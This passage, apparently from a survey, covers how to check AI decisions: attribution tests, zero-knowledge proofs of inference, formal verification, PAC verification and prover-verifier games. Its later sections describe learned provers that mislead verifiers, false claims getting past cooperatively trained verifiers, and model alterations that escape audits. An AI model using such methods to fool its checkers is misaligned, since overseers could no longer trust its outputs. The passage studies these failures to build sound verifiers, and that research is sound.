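Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information remained. They therefore proposed retraining the network after each deletion, a procedure they call ROAR. By this standard,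 the basic methods they tested, including integrated gradients, were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

Retraining introduces a different problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one that made the decision. A low score after retraining shows that the deleted pixels were informative about the label, but the original classifier may have used other pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also find that the shape of the deleted region leaks information about the label, as a bird-shaped hole would. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces this leak and avoids retraining.

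*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can easily score better without containing more information about the classifier. Blurring an existing map can't add such information, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Both tests favour maps that mark solid blocks for deletion. On a set of bird photographs, half of each image was deleted without using any information about the original network. A retrained network had 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed a randomly placed rectangle.

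The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion and got different rankings with different fill-ins. Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even for a linear model. Filling with zeros ranks integrated gradients among the best methods, while adding random noise favours the plain gradient. The reverse test, which starts from an empty image and inserts the highest-ranked pixels, gives steadier rankings, but most of its score comes from images far outside the training data. They propose a fill-in generated from the network itself as a better compromise.

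Attribution methods are still improving on these measures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the best overall ROAD score for its new method on three image classifiers. This score is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues found that blurring alone can improve a ROAD score. The paper also reports that the method's maps overlap well with the object in the picture. But a classifier may recognise a boat by the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water.

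Further progress may be limited where features carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, equally accurate models can rely on such features in different ways, so a faithful ranking will change from one model to the next. This matters more to a bank that retrains its model every month than to an applicant asking about one fixed classifier.

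### When the bank chooses the explanation

In the cases so far, the person computing the attribution wanted to get it right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this cooperative situation from an adversarial one, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. One of its main examples is a refused loan, where the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank would rather not provide them.

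The bank can choose among several defensible explanations. It could compare the applicant with people who also have temporary contracts and repay as much debt as she does, but have never missed a payment. Both methods from the example then attribute 12 points to her missed payments and nothing to her contract or her debt. If the bank instead compares her with people who have missed as many payments and repay as much debt, but have permanent contracts, the methods attribute all 12 points to her contract. A bank that would rather not discuss how it treats temporary workers can use the first comparison without misstating anything.

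Bordt and colleagues show how much room there is for such choices. Four attribution methods gave markedly different accounts of the same model's prediction about one person's income. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual, and fewer than half of those that worked for one type of model also worked for another. In a medical example, they couldn't easily tell the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Wäldchen and colleagues add that whoever builds a network can manipulate many kinds of explanation.

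Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who can rerun the classifier to check whether an explanation is misleading no longer needs the explanation. She can test the classifier for discrimination herself, on data she chooses. Even with the source code and the training data, she couldn't show that the bank picked the wrong explanation, because no single correct one exists.

The second point goes a little too far. In the loan example, anyone who can rerun the classifier can show that clearing the debt would not have reversed the refusal, so any promise to the contrary in a letter would be false. Their advice still holds, because the rerun exposed the error. A stronger objection is that an examiner testing the classifier directly can't try every combination of 20 features, so she needs some idea of where to look. Attributions might provide one, but she should compute them herself,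 because the bank has an incentive to misdirect her.

### Changing the classifier so that the test works

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because classifiers react unpredictably to deleted pixels. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, respond by changing the classifier. They ask for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the output almost the same when a plain colour replaces everything else. Written out, the task is to find the mask m with the fewest ones such that

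E ‖f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, m has a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to erase, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, q is the replacement colour, f returns the class probabilities, and ε is the permitted change. E is the average over randomly drawn colours.

An ordinary network may need a mask that keeps much of the image, because erasing even a patch of sky can change its output. Bhalla and colleagues start from a copy of the original network and alternate between shrinking the masks and retraining the copy. The retraining makes the copy give nearly the same output on a masked image as on the full one, while keeping it close to the original network. Anyone with access to the adapted network can then test an attribution by painting over everything outside the mask and running the network again.

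To find out whether the masks pick out the right pixels, the researchers added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image in a set of chest X-rays. The network learned to rely on the patch alone. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. They scored each method by the overlap between its map and the true patch, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method scored 0.82, the best of the four existing methods scored 0.53, and GradCAM scored zero. On a harder version of the handwritten digits, the new method led by less, 0.46 to 0.39.

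The adapted networks agreed with the originals on at least 99.5% of full images. When shown only the kept pixels, the adapted network matched the original network's answer on the full image 97.5% of the time in the worst case, a hair-colour task. This improves on an ordinary heat map because the recipient can run a simple test and knows what a pass means.

But the X-ray experiment also shows that passing the test guarantees little. The mask isolates the noise patch, the network outputs "healthy" from the patch alone, and the test succeeds, even though the patch has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A radiologist who looked at the mask would reject the diagnosis, while a program that only reran the network would accept it. The agreement rates resemble completeness, since they describe results when someone selects the pixels in good faith. Measuring soundness would require a second search,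 for pixels in the same image that lead the network to a wrong answer. The adaptation also requires the original network and all of its training data, so an outside auditor couldn't do it and the bank would have to.

### Attributions as leads for a developer

Attribution works best for someone who built the model and wants to find its faults. Bordt and colleagues, who reject it for disputes, recommend it for debugging and scientific research, and Wäldchen and colleagues credit such methods with finding biases in established datasets. In the hair-colour task, Bhalla and colleagues' masks for grey-haired people highlighted wrinkles and bow ties as well as hair, a correlation the researchers hadn't known about. A developer could follow up by collecting photographs of grey-haired people without bow ties and measuring the network's accuracy on them.

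The developer can test the map with her own experiment, so she doesn't have to trust it. If the bow ties are irrelevant, she has only lost an afternoon. She also has no reason to mislead herself, and if one method produces nonsense, she can try another. The applicant usually gets one letter, from the opposing party, and can't run an experiment to check it.

Even if she could run it and showed that the list was misleading, her score would still be 21 and the refusal would stand, because the bank didn't use anything in the letter to make its decision. A bad explanation can stop a refusal only if the refusal depends on the explanation, as it does when the ombudsman's program has to reach the same answer using only the entries the bank chose.

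## What can a verifier check about a nonlinear predictor?

An applicant who distrusts the bank's list of factors could ask for a proof instead. She would first have to choose a statement for the bank to prove, because "the classifier works" is too vague. She could choose from several more precise statements, which differ greatly in how hard they are to check and in what she would learn from them.

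| Claim | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| The bank ran the model it committed to | y = f(W, x), where W stands for the committed weights, x for her file and y for the recorded answer |
| The model has a property throughout a region of inputs | For every input x in the region R, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set S |
| The model is nearly the best of its kind | err(h) ≤ opt(H) + ε, where h is the model, H is a class of possible models and opt(H) is the lowest error rate in that class |
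| Evidence supports this decision | The designated verifier reaches y from the certificate alone, with known completeness and soundness |

### Did the bank run the model it committed to?

If a bank used the scheme of Kroll and colleagues for a neural network, each zero-knowledge proof would have to cover every multiplication in the network, possibly billions. A verifier who instead repeated the multiplications would need the weights and about as much computing power as the bank.

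*Sumcheck*, a protocol used in many current systems, replaces the repetition with a test at a random point. Suppose one unit of the network multiplies the inputs 3 and 1 by the weights 2 and 5, which gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. The line 2 + 3t passes through the weights, since it equals 2 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The line 3 − 2t passes through the inputs in the same way. Their product,

g(t) = (2 + 3t)(3 − 2t) = 6 + 5t − 6t²,

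equals 6 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1, which are the two terms of the sum. The prover sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, picks a random t, and compares the polynomial's value there with the product of the two lines.

A prover who claims that the sum is 12 must send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 6t − 6t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if t comes from a large enough range, the verifier will almost certainly detect the false claim. A sum of a million products takes about 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. At the end, the verifier needs only one number computed from the weights and one from the inputs. The prover can supply the first number and use the commitment to show that it was computed from the committed weights.

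Nonlinear steps don't fit this pattern, so the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed public table. A hash of all the messages so far can replace the verifier's random choices, which makes the proof a file that anyone can check later.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies these methods to large language models. The system proves that a committed model with integer weights produced a given text from a given prompt, bit for bit. The weights have to be integers because ordinary floating-point results depend on the hardware and the order of the additions. The proof system calculates with remainders modulo a prime of about two billion, so an equation can hold between remainders when it doesn't hold between the integers. For example, 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7. A dishonest prover could exploit this, so the system also proves that the numbers stay too small to wrap around.

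Proofs now require far fewer resources than they used to. The table compares this system with zkLLM, an earlier system measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the partial proofs in Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), and FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, as Solberg describes it. The hardware differs from row to row.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
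|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One full inference | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens (word fragments) | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of the computation | 1,259 s | 46 s | 4.34 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | About 9 s in batches of 24 | – | 18.8 MB |

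Solberg proves a whole text at once and puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is low enough for a disputed decision, though a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. As recently as November 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of methods for governing AI systems in use, still puts the overhead for the largest models at orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability, which is fair only for uses like proving every answer of a popular chatbot. Most classifiers are also far smaller than these models. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proofs for every model in a standard benchmark for small devices, all made on a single server.

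Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software. A computer has checked the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but the programs that run it have only been tested. A bank with a secret model also needs to know what the proofs reveal about it. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable is meant for public models, and about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to leak a secret one.

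Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only part of the computation. The prover first commits to the intermediate results at the boundaries of all 163 parts and only then learns which parts to prove. It always proves the first and last parts, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 parts is false, a single audit has a 3/161 chance of covering it, or just under 2%. An even chance of covering it requires 37 independent audits of the same fault, and a 95% chance requires 160. Such audits may deter a company that cheats on every request, but they give little assurance about a single loan decision.

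The sampling also fails if the prover can influence it. When the random choice depends only on the prover's own commitments, the prover can fabricate a result, see which parts would be checked, and try again until the check misses the fabrication. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want an outside party to record a single set of commitments and then supply the randomness.

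None of this establishes that the committed model is good, or even that it is the one the bank advertises, because a commitment only binds the bank to particular weights. In an early experiment, Lim and Yong rounded one part of a model so coarsely that it produced nonsense, but a proof that the nonsense came from the committed weights would still have been valid. Rounding also changes outputs in Solberg's system, where the integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Two newer models, however, lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

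### Proving how the bank computed its explanation

*ExpProof* (2025) extends proofs of inference to explanations. It uses LIME, an attribution method that generates many inputs similar to the applicant's file, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. That model's weights become the list of factors. Without a proof, a bank could redraw the similar inputs until it got a list it liked, or make one up.

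With *ExpProof*, the bank publishes commitments to its classifier's weights and to the random number it will use to generate the inputs before any applications arrive. For each applicant, it then proves that the classifier gave the stated answer and that the list is a valid LIME explanation. As part of this proof, it supplies a solution to a related problem, the *dual*, which sets a lower limit on the fitting error. If the error of the bank's linear model is close to that limit, no other linear model can fit much better, so the bank doesn't have to prove every step of the fitting.

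This solves part of the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe, because the bank can no longer change its method for an applicant it would rather not help. But it can still choose a convenient method at the start. The public settings include how widely the similar inputs are spread, and a different spread can produce a different list. Even the best linear fit to a nonlinear classifier may also be poor.

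### Does a property hold for every input in a region?

Rerunning a classifier on chosen files can reveal faults, but it can't rule out faults on untested files. Formal verification can rule them out for precisely specified properties. A program analyses the network's weights and either proves that the property holds throughout a region of inputs or finds an input that violates it. The program needs access to the weights but doesn't need help from a prover.

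Most of this work concerns networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them are enough for XOR:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

When both inputs are 0 or 1, y equals their XOR. Suppose instead that the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and an auditor wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time.

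| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The bound on y is too loose to prove the property, although the property is true. For y to reach 2, both hidden units would have to be 1 at once, which can't happen because one of them is always zero. The interval method doesn't rule this out because it treats the units as if they varied independently.

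A verifier can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y equals h₂, which is also at most 1. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, too many for a program to try in a network with 300 units. Current tools settle many cases without splitting by computing tighter bounds than intervals provide.

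Small regions are easier to check. If each number in the input (0.9, 0.1) can move by up to 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.6 and 1, so h₁ is always on and h₂ is always off. Interval bounds are exact here and put y between 0.6 and 1. If the classifier answers "true" whenever y is above 0.5, no change within this range can alter its answer. Researchers verify this property, called *local robustness*, more often than any other.

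Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation has a short certificate, since anyone can run the offending input through the network. To show that finding one can be hard, they translated 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A simple version of the translation writes true as 1 and false as 0, and gives each clause a unit like

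ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network subtracts all these units from 1, so its output reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The network also has to rule out fractions. If every variable were one half, the three terms of each clause would add up to 1.5, and every formula would appear to have a solution. The expression x − 2 × ReLU(x − ½) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the network adds up these expressions in a second output, which must be zero. An input that meets both conditions exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. (Finding a smallest *sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the output whatever the others are, is believed to be harder still.)

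Verifiers succeed on many real networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
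|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Object classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the choice of problems. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, while the easy transformer problems had been removed. The time limits were modest, averaging 20 minutes per problem for VGG16.

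An auditor who uses these tools has to trust them, and some of their results were wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported, and the winner returned one. ACT reported that the property held in all 200 transformer problems. That may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The proposers of the transformer benchmark also warn that it may fail to expose an unsound tool, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

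A tool that reports a violation must supply the offending input, which the organisers run through the network, but a tool that reports no violation doesn't yet have to supply any evidence. The difference is like that between giving someone a factor of 91, which they can check by division, and telling them that you searched for a factor of 97 and found none. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for reports of no violation as a long-term goal. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round at every step, so an input very close to the limit may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

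Rigorous results are scarce for full-sized language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's next token stays the same under very small changes to its input. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. A larger safety factor removed the errors and lowered the certified share to 40%. Because that factor was chosen from 150 samples, the guarantee is closer to a careful estimate than to a proof. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still calls rigorous reasoning about general-purpose transformers an open question.

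A bank could use formal verification to prove, for example, that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the classifier's answer, for any file in the permitted range. An auditor could not establish this with any practical number of test files. The proof wouldn't rule out the classifier using other entries that correlate with sex.

What matters most to the applicant is that the classifier is correct, but nobody can specify that property precisely. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who could define correctness precisely for such a task probably wouldn't need a neural network. Local robustness is a weak substitute, because a classifier that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust.

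### Is the model nearly the best of its kind?

Correctness is easier to define as an average. Suppose a consultant trains a classifier for the bank and claims that it is about as accurate as any model of that type can be. The bank can easily measure the classifier's error rate. By a standard inequality, about 740 randomly drawn cases with known outcomes are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. It is harder to check whether another model of that type would have done better, because that seems to require training one, which is the work the bank paid the consultant to do.

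*PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification* is meant to avoid this. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised the idea in 2021. A weak verifier exchanges messages with a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. With high probability, the verifier accepts an honest prover's model and rejects any model whose error rate is more than ε above the best in the class. The verifier uses fewer labelled samples than it would need to learn the model alone.

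The saving is possible because testing a description can take much less data than producing one. An application form with 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million possible versions, and estimating how common each one is would take on the order of a million samples. Testing whether all versions are equally common takes only on the order of a thousand, because the number of samples needed is proportional to the square root of the number of versions, a known result cited in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026).

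A verifier of classifiers can do with an even weaker test. Suppose the prover sends a description Q of the real data D. The verifier needs to know only that every model in the class has nearly the same error rate on Q as on D, within ε. Let h be the best model on Q and h* the best on D. Then

err_D(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ε ≤ err_Q(h*) + ε ≤ err_D(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the test, and the middle step holds because h is the best model on Q. So a model chosen using only the prover's description is nearly the best on the real data, even if the description has errors, as long as they don't noticeably affect the performance of any model in the class.

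Bun and colleagues turn tests of this kind into verification protocols. One protocol works for any distribution of the data and covers rules that answer "yes" inside a set of separate rectangles. Such a rule might approve applicants whose income and debt both fall within certain ranges. Most classes of rules in this literature are similar, although *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) credits Mutreja and Shafer with an extension to more general statistical algorithms. These classes are very different from the networks in the verification competition.

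Bun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed for one form of PAC verification. The bound rises with the *Rademacher complexity* of the model class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels. Large neural networks fit random labels very well (Adebayo and colleagues trained networks that memorised shuffled labels), so the verifier may need a great deal of data to check them.

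The verifier must also trust its own samples, which in a bank's case cover only people who received loans. The best model in a poorly chosen class may also be inaccurate. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four rows of XOR right, so if the rows are equally common, a classifier that passes PAC verification against the linear class may still be wrong a quarter of the time.

### Three valid checks and a wrong answer

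XOR also shows why these checks don't establish whether a particular decision is correct. Suppose the task is XOR, but the bank's classifier computes ordinary "or", answering "true" whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least one half. On the input (1, 1), it answers "true", but the correct answer is "false".

A proof of inference would be valid, because the committed classifier did give that answer. Formal verification would confirm that the answer is robust, since moving each input by 0.1 leaves the sum at 1.8 or more. PAC verification against the linear class would also succeed, because no linear classifier has a lower error rate. But a verifier that received the two bits as a certificate and could compute XOR would catch the mistake.

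Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden alterations of a model escape every efficient audit, so inspecting the whole model more closely won't necessarily help. A verifier that tests the evidence for one decision doesn't have to find these alterations, because it can reject an unsupported answer whatever caused it. It does need evidence it can judge and a prover to supply that evidence. In *self-proving models*, the predictor itself is the prover.

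## How can a predictor be trained to convince a verifier that resists being misled?

An ombudsman who knew exactly what evidence justifies refusing a loan could write a program to check refusals. For most classification tasks, nobody knows how to write such a program, so the verifier has to learn from labelled examples, like the classifier it checks. It must learn to use good evidence and reject bad evidence, even when a much more capable prover supplies it. In a prover-verifier game, Anil and colleagues train both networks at once, with partly opposed goals.

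### Two losses that differ in one symbol

The prover receives an input x and sends a message z. The verifier receives the message and whatever part of the input its design lets it process, and assigns a probability p_v to each possible answer. Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss:

Verifier's loss = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)]

Prover's loss = E[−log p_v(y′ | x, z)]

E is the average over inputs and messages, y is the correct answer, and y′ is the answer the prover defends. For a yes-or-no question, y′ is always "yes". With logarithms to base 2, a verifier that gives "yes" a 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 if "yes" is correct and 3.3 if it isn't.

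Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. If it does, y and y′ are the same, and both losses fall as the verifier becomes more confident in "yes". If it doesn't, greater confidence in "yes" lowers the prover's loss but raises the verifier's. The verifier has no advance information about which case applies, so it can rely on the prover's message only to the extent that it can test the message.

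The prover never argues for "no". The verifier answers "no" by default when it receives no good evidence for "yes", just as it would if asked whether 97 is composite, since 97 is prime and nobody can send a factor.

### Who commits first?

Whether this game produces a reliable verifier depends on the order in which the two networks commit and the researchers reveal the *instance*, which is a particular input and its correct answer. A network commits when its weights are fixed, which also fixes how it responds to every possible input. Anil and colleagues compare all eight possible orders, including two in which the networks commit simultaneously.

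They judge each order by its equilibria. When the networks commit simultaneously, this means a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither network can lower its loss by changing only its own rule. When one commits first, it means a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader chooses its rule knowing that the follower will pick its best reply.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
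|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | – |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | – |
| Both networks together, then instance | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | The prover sends nothing useful |
| Any of the four orders with the instance before the verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no evidence |

In the last row, the simplest case, a verifier that already has the picture and its label can commit to always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever is right for that picture. Its loss is then zero, though it hasn't learned to check anything.

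When the verifier commits first, it has to prepare for every input and every prover. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one perfectly complete and sound rule is available to it. If the verifier commits to such a rule, the prover gains nothing from false evidence and does best by sending good evidence wherever it exists, which brings the verifier's loss to zero. Under any flawed rule, the verifier fails on at least one input, so its loss is above zero. The verifier therefore chooses a perfect rule in every equilibrium.

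(The argument has a gap when the prover commits before it sees the instance. A perfect verifier gives false claims a probability of zero, which makes the prover's average loss infinite whatever it sends, so it has no strict reason to send good evidence for true claims. In training, a small penalty on complete certainty keeps the losses finite.)

A prover that commits first does best by revealing nothing. Suppose half of the claims are true and informative messages would let the verifier assign 99% probability to the right answer. The prover's loss would then be 0.01 on true claims and 6.6 on false ones, an average of 3.3. If the prover sends the same empty message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% to each answer, and the prover's loss is 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic. It depends on the logarithm in the prover's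 loss, which penalises a confident rejection very heavily. If the loss were the probability of rejection, it would average one half in both cases.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a perfect protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. Neither network can gain by changing its strategy alone, because the noise carries no information and the verifier would ignore any evidence. Anil and colleagues nevertheless use the simultaneous game in their experiments, because computing how a follower would respond to each change in the leader's weights takes a lot of computation. Every equilibrium of the verifier-first game is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so they look for a simultaneous equilibrium and then test whether it is useful.

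### Evidence that a prover can't forge

The smallest test case is the *binary erasure channel*. The input is a single bit, and the prover always argues that it is 1. The verifier sees only a token chosen by the prover. The prover may not send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, but it may send any other token in either case. Token 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, while tokens other than 0 and 1 prove nothing about the bit.

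Let a be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends token 0 when the bit is 0. If both bits are equally common, the probability that a blank hides a 1 is

(1 − a) / (2 − a − b).

When a and b are both 0.5, the bit is 1 for half of the blanks the prover sends. Token 1 convinces the verifier completely and a blank only half convinces it, so training raises a. Once a reaches 0.9, with b still at 0.5, the bit is 1 for only 17% of blanks, and the verifier learns that a blank probably means 0. When the bit is 0, the prover still does better by sending a blank than by revealing the 0, so training lowers b, which makes a blank even weaker evidence of a 1. Eventually the prover sends token 1 whenever it can, and the verifier answers "1" only when it receives that token.

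Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent reaches this outcome in the simultaneous game if the prover initially sends every permitted token some of the time and the verifier learns fast enough. In the prover-first game, gradient descent instead leads the prover to send blanks whatever the bit is. Their experiment with two small networks and 16 tokens agreed with the theory for simultaneous play. They updated the verifier five times for each prover update, and the verifier found the right protocol after about 400 iterations.

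### Looking for a plus sign

The harder experiment uses pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing one plus sign of 3 by 3 pixels that is either red or blue. The prover receives the whole picture and sends a message of 32 numbers to argue that the plus is blue. The verifier converts the message into four locations, magnifies the picture at each one, and passes the magnified parts to a linear classifier. It can process only part of the picture, so it depends on the prover for directions, but it can ignore them.

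No one specified what the 32 numbers should mean. After training, the prover used them to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it directed the verifier to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected that patch.

The researchers first trained the prover to recognise the colour, because a verifier that receives only noise at the start may learn to ignore the prover permanently. They stopped at about 80% accuracy because fully training the prover made the results worse.

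### Freezing the verifier

The verifier's accuracy during training is not evidence that it checks anything. If the two networks train cooperatively, with the prover always arguing for the correct answer, they can develop a code, as Merlin and Arthur did in the census experiment of Wäldchen and colleagues. For example, one corner of the picture could stand for blue and another for red, and the verifier would be right every time without finding the plus.

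Adversarial training can hide a similar problem. The prover's false messages may accidentally differ from its true ones, and the verifier may learn to recognise that difference instead of checking the evidence. Its accuracy will be high until it is paired with a prover whose false messages lack that difference.

To test for both problems, Anil and colleagues freeze the verifier's weights and strengthen the prover in two ways. In one version, they keep training the prover against the frozen verifier. In the other, they use a powerful optimiser to adjust the message for each input, making the verifier as confident of "yes" as possible. Because the frozen verifier can't adapt to the stronger prover, this also tests whether its rule would have been a good one to commit to first.

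| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | False claims rejected after adversarial training | False claims rejected after cooperative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Message optimised directly | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus sign | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus sign | Message optimised directly | 0.99 | 0.0 |

All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. The paper's tables label the figures for false claims "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true, but its captions also use the term "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The figures must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The zeros therefore mean that the attacks got every false claim past the cooperatively trained verifiers.

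The comparison is convincing because the attacks were the same and only the training differed. The figure of 0.99 is less reliable because it comes from the best of four training runs, at the point in that run where the verifier did best against optimised messages, and performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier might accept false evidence that their optimiser failed to find. Anyone relying on such a verifier should use one set of attacks to choose when to stop training and another to measure soundness.

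### Two debaters and a judge

In a game with one prover, the verifier has to detect a false claim by itself. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) helps the verifier by adding an opponent to challenge the prover. Two debaters defend different answers about an image to a judge, who sees only the few pixels they reveal. Each debater's loss depends on whether the judge chooses its answer.

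Suppose the image shows a handwritten 9, and one debater argues for 9 while the other argues for 4. The debater for 4 reveals ink on the vertical stroke, which both digits have. The debater for 9 can respond by revealing ink at the top of the loop, where a 4 with an open top would be blank. Neither debater can make up pixels. A lone prover arguing for 4 could show only the strokes that support its case, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to reveal what the debater for 4 left out.

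In theory, debate is much more powerful than the game with one prover and one message, which can settle only problems in NP. With debaters that have unlimited computing power and a judge that runs in polynomial time, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, points out that early work on debate applied it only to very simple problems. In the version the paper defines formally, the judge must side with one of the debaters, so it can't avoid a mistake if both defend wrong answers. The verifier in a Merlin-Arthur classifier may instead answer "don't know".

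Anil and colleagues use their game to discover a way of checking that should keep working after the game is over. They interpret Irving and colleagues as hoping instead that the presence of an opponent would itself make the judge robust.

### Several rounds of questions

The guarantee for verifier-first games requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim. This excludes most of what makes interactive proofs powerful, because any problem that has a proof system with such a verifier is already in NP. The proof about squares modulo x does not meet this requirement, since a cheating prover always has some chance of guessing correctly. Hammond and Adam-Day show that once the verifier may make errors, a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium, or an equilibrium without being valid.

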